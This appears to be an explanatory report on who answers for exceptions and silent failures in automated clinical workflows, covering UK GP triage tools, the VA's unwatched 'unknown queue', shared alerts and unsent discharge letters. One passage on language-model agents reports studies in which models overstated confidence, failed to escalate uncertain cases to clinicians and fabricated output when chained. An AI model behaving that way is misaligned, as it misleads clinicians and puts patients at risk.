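# Accountability for exceptions and failures in automated clinical decision workflows

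## What is an exception in an automated clinical workflow, and what does owning one mean?

An automated clinical decision workflow is a sequence of steps in which software decides, or largely decides, what happens next to a patient's case. Health services increasingly use such software to sort appointment requests by urgency, send referrals and test orders to departments, clear normal results and renew repeat prescriptions. Designers tend to start from the ordinary case. Lerner, Christov and colleagues (2011) noted in *Exception Handling Patterns for Process Modeling* that process models typically describe how work goes when everything turns out as desired, and that real processes rarely run so smoothly. When a case departs from the plan, the patient depends on someone noticing and having both the means and the duty to act.

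General practice (family medicine) in England has many examples. Over 95% of practices had an online consultation tool by 2022, according to *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a 2024 report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). Since 1 October 2025, NHS England has required practices to keep these tools open throughout core hours, at least for non-urgent appointment requests, medication queries and administrative requests.

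### One request, five exits

*Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluates one triage tool in UK practices. The patient picks one of about 100 questionnaires and fills it in. Rules written with clinical advice use the answers to suggest which team should handle the case, by what means (a visit, a call or a text) and how urgently. A separate module compares any free text with an index of worrying phrases and raises the urgency if it finds a near match. A member of staff, a doctor in some practices and an administrator in others, accepts all three suggestions with one click or changes them. Somebody then books the appointment and a clinician attends it.

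An invented patient, a 61-year-old woman, has had a cough for a week and has been short of breath on the stairs since last night. She opens the tool on Monday morning. In a correct completion, she ticks "breathless", the rules suggest an urgent face-to-face appointment with a doctor, a receptionist clicks to accept, and a GP listens to her chest that afternoon.

Suppose instead that she skips most of the questions. The rules then have too little information, so the tool makes no recommendation and a person has to decide. This is escalation, the transfer of a case from software to a person (or from one person to another with more authority). The design is sensible, but the tool signals escalation only by leaving a field blank, and the developer also built it to leave that field blank for forms it ignores, such as medication reviews. A receptionist cannot tell from the empty field alone whether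 the software skipped a routine form or had too little information about a sick patient.

Her request can also expire if the suggestion is right but nobody opens the inbox until Wednesday. GPs told HSSIB that they worried about the "unknown" risk in requests no one had yet read. Something similar happened to Allan Hamilton, who emailed his practice on 14 November 2023 to say that he had difficulty breathing and wanted advice. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment. On 19 November he was found unresponsive at home, having died of lobar pneumonia. Mutch (2024), the senior coroner for South Manchester, found in her report, *Allan Hamilton*, that the surgery had no system for tracking emailed queries and no clear way of triaging them. Because he had emailed instead of using the online tool, nothing was timing the practice's response.

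A fourth possibility is that delivery fails. The woman's phone shows her request as "sent", but it never reaches anyone who can act on it. HSSIB's investigators watched administrators copy text by hand from the tool into the patient record, and saw several requests that had ended up in the wrong patient's notes. On a far larger scale, medical orders for US veterans went to a queue that staff did not know existed.

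The last exit is a confident wrong answer. She chooses a questionnaire for colds, which has no question about stairs. The rules suggest a routine call, the receptionist accepts, and the record shows a promptly triaged request. HSSIB describes a similar real case, although people rather than software made the mistake. A patient with a history of skin cancer was waiting for a non-urgent dermatology appointment and sent a second request because the skin problem was getting worse, but did not mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff assumed that the hospital was already following the patient up and marked the new request routine. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient later needed complex surgery.

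Since the October 2025 change, there has been a public dispute over requests that look routine but are not. The Journal (2025) relayed accounts that GPs gave to Pulse, a magazine for the profession, of patients reporting difficulty breathing, rectal bleeding and severe vomiting on forms meant for non-urgent problems. The evidence consists of doctors' reports and a poll about their worries, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed. The BMA's *DHSC/NHSE engagement with IT software providers and solutions to ‘necessary safeguards’* (2025), a letter from the doctors' trade union, describes the safeguard that the government accepted, an on-screen message telling people with urgent requests to phone or walk in. This message can only help patients who already know that their problem is urgent.

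### Exception, failure state, silent failure

An exception is a case that the automated path cannot, or should not, complete as designed. "Should not" includes cases that the path completes without difficulty but gets wrong, such as that of the woman whose breathlessness was recorded as a cold. A failure state is the condition a case is left in after the automated path has failed, whether or not anyone has been told. For example, the case may be unread in an inbox or filed under someone else's name. An escalated case is an exception but not yet a failure. It becomes a failure if the person it was sent to never picks it up.

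A silent failure is a lost or wrongly decided case that the system reports as normal. Engineers use the phrase more narrowly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out to standardize the field's vocabulary, reserves it for a system that delivers no output at all. The paper separates content failures (the information is wrong) from timing failures (it comes too early or too late), and signalled failures from unsignalled ones. In these terms, the misfiled cold is an unsignalled content failure. The clinical definition has to be wider because a triage tool can fail a patient while producing plausible output.

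Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what a system is for, not by its written specification. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, and people can reasonably dispute whether it did. Pulse reported one such dispute. A patient died after software automatically moved a prescription from the repeat list to the list of past prescriptions. A coroner warned that the feature might endanger patients, and the supplier, Optum, challenged the warning.

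### Three kinds of software, three kinds of signal

Whether staff learn of an exception depends a good deal on what sort of program produced it.

Rule-based routing software, like the tool that Wilson and colleagues studied, can at least return no recommendation. Its developer can also rerun an old case to see which rule fired, but that explanation comes too late for the person who clicked "accept". Rules can also become outdated. Before full deployment, the developer had revised some questionnaires but had not yet updated the rules to match.

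A predictive model is a program that has learned from past cases to estimate something, such as the probability that a patient needs hospital care. It returns a number for almost any input in the right format, even for a patient unlike anyone in its training data. Cases go to a person instead only if the designers add a threshold for handing them over. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes systems that defer selected cases to human experts in roughly this way. Deferral works only as well as the model estimates its own uncertainty, and showing that estimate to staff does not reliably solve this problem. In several experiments in the review, some styles of explanation led users to infer more certainty than the software warranted.

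Language-model agents are programs built on a large language model that carry out several steps in a row, such as reading a message, looking up the record and booking a slot. Their output is fluent whether or not it is right. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a preprint based on 20 interviews in the United States, collects findings from earlier studies. One evaluation found that strong models often overstated their confidence or failed to escalate to a clinician when they were uncertain. In another, agents that rarely made things up when run alone did so at rates approaching 14% when linked in a chain, because later components filled the gap left by an early error. One benchmark gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details, so a developer who trains for that score has no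 reason to build an agent that stops and asks.

Staff may not know which of the three they are using. HSSIB found that several online tools included AI that advised on triage, and that staff varied in how well they understood what it did and how accurate it was. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes an evaluation that is under way because little is known about how well such triage works.

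### The types of exception and the possible responses

*Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) classified exceptions in business software long before these tools reached clinics. In the paper's terms, a case, such as one patient's request, consists of work items, the separate steps that people or programs carry out. The paper identifies five types of exception, drawn from the research literature and the commercial systems of the time. The clinical examples below are illustrations.

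| Type | What has gone wrong | Clinical instance |
|---|---|---|
| Work item failure | A step cannot go any further | The link to the patient record drops while a request is transferring |
| Deadline expiry | A step has not started or finished on time | Nobody has read an urgent request by noon |
| Resource unavailability | The data or the person that a step needs is missing | The only GP who reviews skin photographs is on leave |
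| External trigger | An event elsewhere changes what should happen | A hospital admits the patient while her request is waiting |
| Constraint violation | A condition that must always hold has broken | A repeat prescription is about to go out although the patient's blood test is overdue |

A response then has three parts. The first concerns the work item itself. Russell and colleagues list fifteen options, which fall into six kinds of action. The options depend on whether the item has been offered to several people, allocated to one, or already started.

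| Move | Clinical instance |
|---|---|
| Leave the item where it is | The duty doctor gets a reminder and keeps the request |
| Offer it again | The request returns to the shared inbox when a GP goes home ill |
| Reallocate it | A manager gives it to a different GP by name |
| Restart it | A nurse begins a phone assessment again after the call drops |
| Force it to fail | Staff reject an unreadable form, and no booking follows |
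| Force it to complete | The system marks an unread result as reviewed, and the patient gets a text saying that all is well |

The second part concerns everything else in progress. Staff can let the rest of the case continue (the blood test goes ahead while they sort out the triage), cancel its remaining steps because the patient is now in hospital, or cancel steps in every case of the same kind, as a practice might on discovering a faulty questionnaire. The third part is recovery. Staff can do nothing, which is fine for a duplicate request. They can roll back, for example by withdrawing a wrong prescription before the patient collects it. Or they can compensate by running an extra task to repair the damage, such as phoning the patient and arranging a visit the same day. With fifteen options for the first part and three for each of the others, there are 135 combinations, though not every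 one suits every type of exception.

The scheme is useful mostly because it makes designers decide in advance how to handle exceptions, but it carries over to medicine imperfectly. The paper's worked example is a firm that ships orders and can give a customer a small credit for a late parcel, but no one can undo three days of untreated pneumonia. Forcing an item to fail or to complete is also riskier in a clinic than in a warehouse, because either action takes the item off the list of open work even though the patient may be no better.

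Russell and colleagues checked eight workflow products and modelling languages against their scheme. Only deadline expiry had wide support, and none of the eight could handle resource unavailability, which includes having no one to do the work. Those were general business products of about 2006, so the result is weak evidence about current clinical software, but it is still worth asking suppliers which exceptions their products handle. Russell and colleagues also assume that a system can detect an exception, and its type, as soon as it occurs, and that designers can write responses only for types they expect. Their scheme therefore leaves out silent failures. A designer can make some of these detectable by writing a constraint, such as "every request received today has a recorded outcome by six o'clock", which turns a lost request into a visible violation. No such simple rule catches the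 breathless woman filed under colds, because her request does have a recorded outcome, even though it is wrong.

### Task, accountability, cause and liability

All fifteen options move a work item or change its status, but none determines who is accountable for the patient. People easily confuse that question with three others.

The simplest form of ownership is doing the task. The receptionist who clicked "accept" did the triage. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for the outcome, and it can lie with someone who never touched the case. HSSIB heard that each practice was accountable for fitting an online tool into its own processes, even though many practices said they had little time, expertise or support to do this, and some had had little choice of tool.

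Harm usually has several causes, and identifying them is a question of fact. In the skin cancer case, the local investigator pointed to the information the tool asked for, how it worked with the systems holding the patient's history, and how the practice had connected it to its other procedures. A developer who left out a question may have helped cause harm without owing that patient an explanation. A partner may have to account for harm even if she was on holiday and did nothing to cause it.

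Legal liability, the narrowest of the four, is whether the law makes someone pay or punishes them, and it varies by country. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that current US malpractice law puts doctors in a "double bind", responsible whether they follow harmful advice from software or ignore helpful advice. Who deserves moral blame is a separate question.

The Hamilton case shows how separate cause, liability, the power to act and answerability can be. Mutch found that, on the balance of probabilities, Hamilton would not have died when he did had he seen a doctor on 14 November. She did not address civil or criminal liability, which an English inquest may not decide. She sent her report to SSP Health, the company that owns the practice, and to the Department of Health and Social Care, because they had the power to act. The Pike Practice's *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024) stated that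 the practice had never encouraged the use of email, that it had a robust triage system for calls and online forms, and that it did not expect to learn of medical problems by email. All of that may be true, but it amounts to saying that nobody was answerable for the email route by which the message arrived.

Research offers little help in choosing between arrangements, because the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed often discussed accountability and rarely tested it.

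### What an owner needs

An owner is the named person or staffed role that must bring a case to a safe outcome and answer for it, even if other people carry out every task. The role can be "the duty doctor", provided that someone is on duty. Assigning the case to "the practice" is not enough, because no individual there would know that the case is theirs to handle.

Owning an exception starts with noticing it. When a failure is silent, the only person in a position to notice may be the patient, who is waiting and assumes the wait is normal. Mutch recorded evidence that an electronic system works only if staff check regularly for new contacts, leave a clear audit trail, and have medically qualified colleagues to do the triage.

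Someone who notices an exception can do little about it without the authority to act. HSSIB's observers saw a father come to a reception desk at half past nine, after a night shift, to get an urgent appointment for his sick son. The receptionist sent him to the online tool, but he had already tried it and it had closed. The receptionist had no appointments left to give him, so told him to ring 111, the health service's telephone line.

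Time is the scarcest item on the list. The British Medical Association recommends a limit of 25 patient contacts a day for safe care, and some GPs told HSSIB that they often exceeded it. Information can be missing even when the other conditions are met. The second skin request, for example, arrived without the history that would have changed its priority.

The last duty is to close the case, which means reaching a safe outcome for the patient, not just clearing an entry from a list. On 17 November somebody at the practice read Mr Hamilton's email and replied, but as far as the coroner's account shows, nobody was responsible for finding out how he was.

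## What happened when US veterans' medical orders went to a queue nobody watched?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health service. In May 2018 it signed a $10 billion contract with the software company Cerner for a new electronic health record, its fourth attempt since 2001 to replace the old one, according to Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026). The Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, was the first hospital to switch over, on 24 October 2020. By the end of June 2021, more than 11,000 orders for scans, tests and appointments had gone to a list that hospital staff could not see.

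The main account is *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), an investigation by the Department of Veterans Affairs' internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG). Oracle bought Cerner about five weeks before the report came out.

### How an order disappeared

A doctor who wanted to see a patient again in four weeks opened an order and chose a clinic from a drop-down menu. Only certain locations could receive each type of order, and Cerner was responsible for matching order types to locations in the software. The menu listed every location at the hospital, whether or not it matched. If the doctor picked one that didn't, the software let her sign the order, showed it as successfully placed, and sent it to the "unknown queue". The clinic's schedulers didn't receive the order, so nobody called the patient.

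The failure was silent, so the doctor had no reason to check, and staff who went looking could not open the queue. A leader at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of the department that runs its hospitals, compared the arrangement to a post office stuffing undeliverable mail behind a bush. A Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily report of the queue's contents, and staff then cancelled each order and re-entered it with a matching location. The VHA could not produce that report itself until 11 March 2022. Radiology staff with a particular level of access could find their unprocessed orders in a "virtual room", which a technician had discovered.

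The old record system caught the same mistake immediately. An expert on that system told the inspectors that it shows an alert for an invalid order and doesn't let the doctor sign it.

None of this involved machine learning. The software looked up fixed matches between orders and places, so the case is no evidence about how well predictive models or language-model agents judge patients. But any kind of software can have an exception queue like the unknown queue, where cases wait after the automated path has stopped. The success message confirmed only that the doctor had signed, and a more sophisticated program can just as easily report a referral as done when no one has received it.

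The software had already put the veterans' undeliverable orders in one queue, so someone only had to read it to find the failures. A predictive model's errors are harder to find because the model does not list the patients it has misjudged.

### What the lost orders did to patients

Of the orders sent to the unwatched queue, 8,531 were for radiology, mostly X-rays. The other 2,512 included follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals. One patient had 29 orders in the queue.

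In June 2021, VHA began a clinical review to make sure staff had acted on the orders and to assess patients for harm from the delay. The reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events.

| Level of harm | VHA's definition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 |
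| Minor | No injury, no longer stay and no higher level of care | 95 |

One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran in their 60s with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist saw the patient, who denied suicidal thoughts, and they agreed to restart antidepressants and meet again in a month. The psychiatrist's order for that appointment went to the unknown queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the visit, the patient called a crisis line from a park, with a razor and a plan to use it. The patient let the responder call emergency services, and a hospital outside the VA system admitted them to its mental health unit.

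Not all of the "minor" cases were trivial. In March 2021 a doctor ordered diabetes education and treatment for a patient whose diabetes was out of control. The appointment took place in May 2022, only because somebody had placed a second order. Inspectors found in the patient's record that a new doctor had seen the patient in April 2022, when the diabetes was still uncontrolled, and had newly diagnosed kidney disease caused by it. The label "no injury" is too confident for this case, even though nothing in the record proves that the 14-month delay damaged the kidneys.

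About 12% of the assessments found an adverse event. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all 11,000 orders, because the reviewers assessed only a fraction of that number. VHA's own staff made the judgements, and the inspectors did not independently verify the data. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2022) told Congress that VHA's reviewers first counted 148 events and later added the second major harm. The inspectors learned of that harm only in July 2022.

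The first round of reviewing the queue took staff over 400 hours, and a second review by physicians took almost 56 more. A hospital leader estimated that staff then spent 597 hours completing the review and carrying out the orders.

### Four days to find, sixteen months to open

Patients asked the radiology department about scans that nobody had scheduled, and a technician reported a lost order four days after the switch. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 others. But orders kept arriving in the queue, which held an average of 1,221 that December, according to Cerner's figures.

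| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | The technician files the first trouble ticket |
| May 2021 | A VHA patient safety team goes to Spokane |
| June 2021 | A VHA leader identifies removing unmatched locations from the menu as a fix |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing them |
| December 2021 | The safety team presents the queue as one of the three most serious of 60 safety concerns |
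| February 2022 | Cerner adds an alert for doctors who choose an unmatched location |
| 11 March 2022 | VHA can list the queue's contents for itself |
| 16 May 2022 | The inspectors run that list and find 206 orders |
| 23 June 2022 | They run it again and find 522 |

The last entry became notorious because, at a meeting the same day, the executive director of the office that manages the new record system told the inspectors that work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 orders in the queue that morning, across six medical centres.

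These two figures measure different things. In a memo sent two weeks later, Deputy Secretary of Veterans Affairs Donald Remy gave 28 as the average for Mann-Grandstaff alone in May and said the hospital had only five on the day of the meeting. Both numbers may well be correct. A count on one morning also doesn't show how long each order had been waiting, and even a well-run queue is not always empty. Still, an average from the hospital that had worked on the problem longest could not show that the work was complete at the other five hospitals. On 5 July, VHA's safety staff sent the programme office new reports, including one of a rise in orders for remote mental health appointments going into the queue.

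### The argument over whose failure it was

In his memo, Remy accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations but said their draft contained "material errors or omissions". They disagreed mainly about the queue's purpose. Remy wrote that it was designed as a failsafe, to catch orders that the system could not deliver so that staff could correct them. The inspectors removed the word "dysfunction" from the final version and agreed that the queue worked as intended, but maintained that its design and operation had led to harm. The queue only stored the psychiatric patient's order. A failsafe in the stricter sense, an independent check that every patient has reached a recorded outcome, would have shown that the patient had no appointment.

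Remy reported that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest emphatically wanted to keep the queue and thought that, now that they knew how to use it, it made veterans safer. The inspectors replied that keeping or scrapping it was a false choice. The leaders' view is good evidence for a queue that staff can see and have learned to work through, but Mann-Grandstaff did not have that in 2020.

Remy also attributed most undelivered orders to human error, such as data entry mistakes, but the inspectors found that the evidence did not support this. A clinician did pick the wrong option from the menu, but the menu included options that were bound to fail, and the software accepted the signature. Remy's own list of remedies also suggests a software problem, since it begins with an alert for doctors and a daily job that hides unusable locations.

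He also objected to counting the radiology orders as "unfilled". Most VA hospitals do not let clinicians schedule radiology, he argued, so these orders came from walk-in patients for whom clinicians had generated orders by mistake. The inspectors answered that radiology was the first service to notice lost orders and that its staff had to deal with each one. They also traced the 2,000 orders found on the second day to staff re-entering radiology orders by hand from the old system, so the walk-in explanation doesn't fit that batch. Some of the other radiology orders may have been redundant, but even if all of them were, Remy conceded that the remaining 2,512 orders had gone unfilled.

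It is harder to establish who knew about the queue before the launch. Cerner's customers had been reporting problems with it on a help forum since 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client had one. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop in Kansas City as proof that VA staff had discussed it before the launch. According to documents Cerner produced, a VA leader had approved it, but that leader and the leader's supervisor both said they had not known about it. The programme office could not find the email that supposedly recorded the approval, and the Cerner vice president whom the company put forward as its expert knew of no briefing. Somebody may have agreed to a setting in a meeting, but a scheduler in Spokane would not have known from that to check a list. The notice to hospital staff that Remy attached as evidence is dated 23 September 2021, eleven months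 after the launch.

Remy wanted a comparison with undelivered orders in the old system, arguing, reasonably, that any system handling so many orders will lose some. The inspectors rejected the comparison because the old software prevented doctors from signing invalid orders. They also disputed his claim of "immediate action" by citing the dates of the repairs.

The sharpest exchange was over admitting harm. Remy wrote that the backlog had "potentially resulted in harm", although VHA's own clinicians had already classified the harms. In April 2022 the programme office's executive director had told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients. VHA staff had sent the director details of such harms in December 2021.

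### Who controlled what

Behind the argument lay a division of control in which no party had everything it needed to look after a lost order.

| Party | What it controlled | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cerner | The matches, the menu, the alert and, until March 2022, the only list of lost orders | The clinical knowledge to tell which order was urgent |
| The VA programme office | Preparing, launching and maintaining the system | Day-to-day contact with the patients and their orders |
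| The hospital | Choosing locations, re-entering orders and contacting patients | Sight of the queue and the power to change the menu |

One hospital leader explained that staff had to read a patient's chart to judge how urgent a lost order was, so Cerner could not handle the queue alone. Another thought Cerner should at least monitor the queue and tell doctors which orders to re-enter, because the design was "a set up for clinician failure" and every hour spent on the queue reduced patients' access to care. By May 2022, a VHA leader was complaining that Cerner seemed to expect the department to prove that every gap was real, and asked for a weekly meeting.

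Remy called the backlog a shared failure, saying that staff did not tend to the queue for six weeks and Cerner did not remind them to. His account does not identify anyone who was responsible for bringing those patients to a safe outcome, though it may divide the causes fairly. The inspectors said their findings did not establish legal liability. The department's later arrangement was better because each site was to have one person who checked the queue daily and two trained backups. Remy reported that this was in place before the launches at Walla Walla, Roseburg and White City. Doctors who could not find the right location could also choose a new menu option that sent the order to a separate queue for correction.

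Those arrangements still depended on the hospitals' own efforts. Facility leaders told the inspectors that neither the programme office nor VHA had taken part in the continuing work since the leaders set up their process with VHA's patient safety centre.

### What became of the queue

The inspectors had asked for a review of why Cerner had not told the department about the queue, and for an evaluation of the queue and the process for managing it. VA OIG closed the request for a review on 28 September 2022, marked "not implemented", so the dispute over what Cerner told the department ended without the review that might have resolved it. VA OIG closed the request for an evaluation as implemented on 13 February 2023.

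In April 2023 the department paused most further launches because of usability problems and patient safety concerns at the existing sites. Two years later, VA OIG (2025) still cited the queue as an example of harm from the new system. As preparations to restart launches began, the inspectors counted 32 recommendations about the programme that the department had not fully carried out, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026).

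FedScoop's *VA's renewed EHR rollout 'has been phenomenal' so far, secretary claims* (2026) reports that launches of the electronic health record resumed at four Michigan hospitals on 11 April 2026, and that the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, Doug Collins, called the result "phenomenal". That August, Baumgartner (2026), a congressman from Washington state, wrote to ask how the department would resolve recommendations closed as "not implemented". FedScoop's *VA's EHRM oversight holes must be addressed, House Republican says* pointed out that none of the reports he mentioned contained a recommendation with that status. The report on the queue contains one, but his letter did not mention the queue.

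By November the system was running at 19 sites. MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026) quotes Paul Lawrence, the current Deputy Secretary, as saying there had been "no critical patient safety issues" since the 2026 launches. He also said the department was watching order queues more closely so that requests would not go unnoticed. That is encouraging, but he didn't say how many orders were in the unknown queue, and "critical" may not cover less serious events, such as the 147 of the 149 earlier events that were moderate or minor on VHA's scale.

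Other evidence from 2026 concerns the record system as a whole and cannot settle the matter. In a letter described in FedScoop's *VA secretary*, Collins acknowledged that staff filed more safety reports after a launch but attributed this to closer surveillance and a strong reporting culture, not to more harm. The Nurses Organization of Veterans Affairs said that reports peak at three times their earlier level and are still above it after two years. More reports can mean more danger or more openness, so the totals alone don't show whether harm increased. FedScoop's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors* reported that an Oracle executive estimated at a House hearing that 1,000 to 1,800 patient safety tickets were more than 90 days old. The executive also said that the company resolved such tickets in weeks if not days, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. *VA physicians’ and dentists’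 association urges pause in new health record system* (Graham, 2026) reported that the association wanted independent safety reviews before any more hospitals switched over.

A current count of the orders in the unknown queue at all 19 sites, with the age of each order, would be much more informative than any of these statements. VHA has been able to list the queue's contents since March 2022.

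## How else do automated workflows lose a patient's case?

A health service can lose a case even without an unwatched queue like the one that received the veterans' orders in Spokane. Two doctors can receive the same alert and each leave it to the other. A finished letter can never leave the hospital. Software can reject a patient's photograph and leave her to find a specialist herself, or it can omit her from the list of people to invite.

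### One alert, two doctors

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) found that alerting a second clinician was associated with worse follow-up. The study covered outpatients at a VA hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics between November 2007 and June 2008, when clinicians relied on a single electronic inbox for abnormal results. If a radiologist marked a scan as abnormal and in need of action, the system alerted the clinician who had ordered it. If that clinician was a trainee, a subspecialist or someone standing in, the system also alerted the patient's regular primary care doctor. Alerts left the inbox once somebody opened them, or lapsed after two weeks if nobody did.

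Of 123,638 scans and X-rays, 1,196 triggered an alert. Nobody opened 217 of these alerts (18.1%) within two weeks. The researchers also searched the patients' notes for any response within four weeks, such as a phone call, a further test or a referral. If they found none, they usually phoned the clinician to ask about unrecorded follow-up. They concluded that 92 results (7.7%) had received no timely follow-up, including about 71 whose alerts had been opened, as estimated from the percentages below. Opening the alert made little difference. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

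When two clinicians received the alert, the odds that neither opened it were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.02, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.36), as were the odds of no timely follow-up (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). Odds are failures divided by successes, and because most alerts succeeded, doubling the odds nearly doubles the failure rate. A shared alert counted as followed up if either clinician acted, so pairs did worse despite having two chances to follow up. AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored study shows* reported that 53 of the 92 neglected results had gone to at least two physicians.

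This was an observational study, and the system sent a second alert only when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the scan. Those patients' care was already split between clinicians, which may explain some of the difference. The lower end of the interval for follow-up is also close to 1, which would mean no effect. Singh and colleagues suggested that each clinician may have assumed the other was acting, and seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that follow-up was someone else's job. But involving another clinician sometimes helped. Of the 74 alerts that trainees never opened but that still got a documented response, a different clinician responded to 40. Without the second alert, some patients who now get follow-up might not, so it would be safer to keep it and decide in advance which recipient has to act.

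Of the 92 neglected results, 62 were suspected new cancers, and 26 led to a new diagnosis within nine months, 11 of them cancer. When the researchers phoned about a neglected result, they urged the clinician to act, and a week later half of the 92 had received appropriate action. Results that a radiologist had also discussed with a clinician in person or by phone were much less likely to go without follow-up (odds ratio 0.12), but radiologists probably had these conversations only about emergencies, so the conversations themselves may explain little of the difference.

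Newer research suggests that the confusion seen in Houston persists. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, a systematic review, describes primary care doctors who were unsure whether follow-up was their responsibility and who had too much information in their electronic inboxes. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* looked at an Australian emergency department before and after it introduced electronic acknowledgement. Beforehand, 1,167 of 1,654 radiology reports on discharged patients (71%) had a documented acknowledgement. Raising that share is worthwhile, but the Houston results suggest that acknowledging a report doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

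Software can also search for patients whose follow-up is late. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, another review, describes a randomised trial in which such a search shortened the time to diagnostic evaluation for several cancers. In a second trial, alerts escalated from email to a phone call and then to a clinical director. Follow-up became more timely, but some clinicians didn't respond, which limited the benefit.

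A single sentence in a letter can also make two organisations responsible for the same task. HSSIB's *Failing to communicate* describes a discharge letter that asked both the hospital and the GP to arrange the same follow-up appointment. Neither organisation's system flagged appointments that nobody had made. GPs said that sometimes they could find out only by ringing the hospital or hearing from the patient.

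### Letters that never left the hospital

In September 2023, Newcastle Hospitals, which runs NHS hospitals in north-east England, discovered documents in its electronic record that it might never have sent to GPs. In *Patient related documentation*, it announced a review of 24,000 documents from the previous five years, including discharge summaries and clinic letters.

The letters got stuck at the last step, sign-off. The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters* explained that when one member of staff drafted a letter, a second clinician had to sign it off. Without a correct sign-off, the letter stayed in a consultant's document folder. Computing's *24,000 letters to patients lost by NHS hospital*, citing the BBC, added that the senior clinician first had to change their user status to "signing clinician". The person who drafted the letter had finished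 it, and the GP had no reason to expect one on any particular day.

The 24,000 documents include internal ones that may never have been meant for a GP, so the figure is not a count of lost letters. The trust's chief operating officer told Pulse that the documents amounted to less than 0.3% of all patient contacts. That comparison is not very reassuring, because many contacts need no letter and the risk depends on what the missing letters contained. The Independent reported that 6,000 of the letters dated from the previous year, and that the trust told staff to record any harm they found.

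Newcastle was one of many such cases. Pulse's investigation found that hospitals had failed to send more than 700,000 documents to GPs. Some of the causes were technical. For example, Pulse reported that Hampshire Hospitals failed to send 1,764 letters electronically because of what a spokesperson called "a national IT issue".

HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, published in 2025, found few incidents of that kind. In most incidents investigators saw, the software worked as configured, and the configuration relied on someone remembering a manual step. One hospital unit had no clear process for signing off discharge summaries, and some went unsent for about a year until a GP got in touch. The hospital found several near misses and one patient who had been harmed.

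Other patients came to harm because a summary was missing or out of date. One doctor drafted a summary before a patient's bile-duct procedure and clicked "completed" instead of "save", and nobody updated it. When the patient later saw a GP about continuing pain, the GP did not know about the procedure. The patient died of pancreatitis, a recognised complication of the procedure. In another case, hospital staff changed the insulin of a patient who had stayed in the emergency department under a medical team. The hospital had no process to ensure that someone wrote a summary for such patients. A community nurse, unaware of the change, gave the patient insulin at home, and the patient became unresponsive and had to go back into hospital.

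The standard contract for English hospitals requires them to issue a discharge summary to the GP within 24 hours. But staff told HSSIB that their record systems didn't help them see whether a summary had gone, so they "assumed" that it had. GPs regarded the patient's own copy as an important backup, while some ward staff thought patients didn't need one because the GP would have the summary.

Sending more letters can make the problem worse. In one hospital's software, clicking "complete" repeatedly sent duplicates, and clicking it too early could send a blank summary. Practices that receive many such documents learn to treat a second version as a copy. Community services can make the same mistake. Staff at one community provider received a letter asking for wound care, then two asking for insulin, and did not process the later two. Four days after discharge, the patient was found unwell with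 a life-threatening complication of diabetes. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* announces a further investigation, into electronic referrals for ongoing care.

### When software cannot read the picture

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, before a patient notices any sight loss. Screening programmes photograph the retina to catch the damage early. In Thai clinics, nurses assessed the photographs and sent them to an ophthalmologist. Google built a deep learning system to grade the photographs on the spot. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics.

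When the system could not grade a photograph, the patient had to go to another clinic to see a specialist. A safe program should not grade an image that is too poor to read, but the patient then had to travel, perhaps for a healthy eye, and the nurse could no longer see what happened to the case. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, so they could not reliably grade them in the system's place. Such a referral protects a patient only if she can make the trip and somebody notices when she doesn't arrive.

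In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety mechanism. The study covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), a figure that combines suspected disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. A referral does not guarantee that the patient will be examined. Reviewing every image also takes up the specialists' time that automation was supposed to save.

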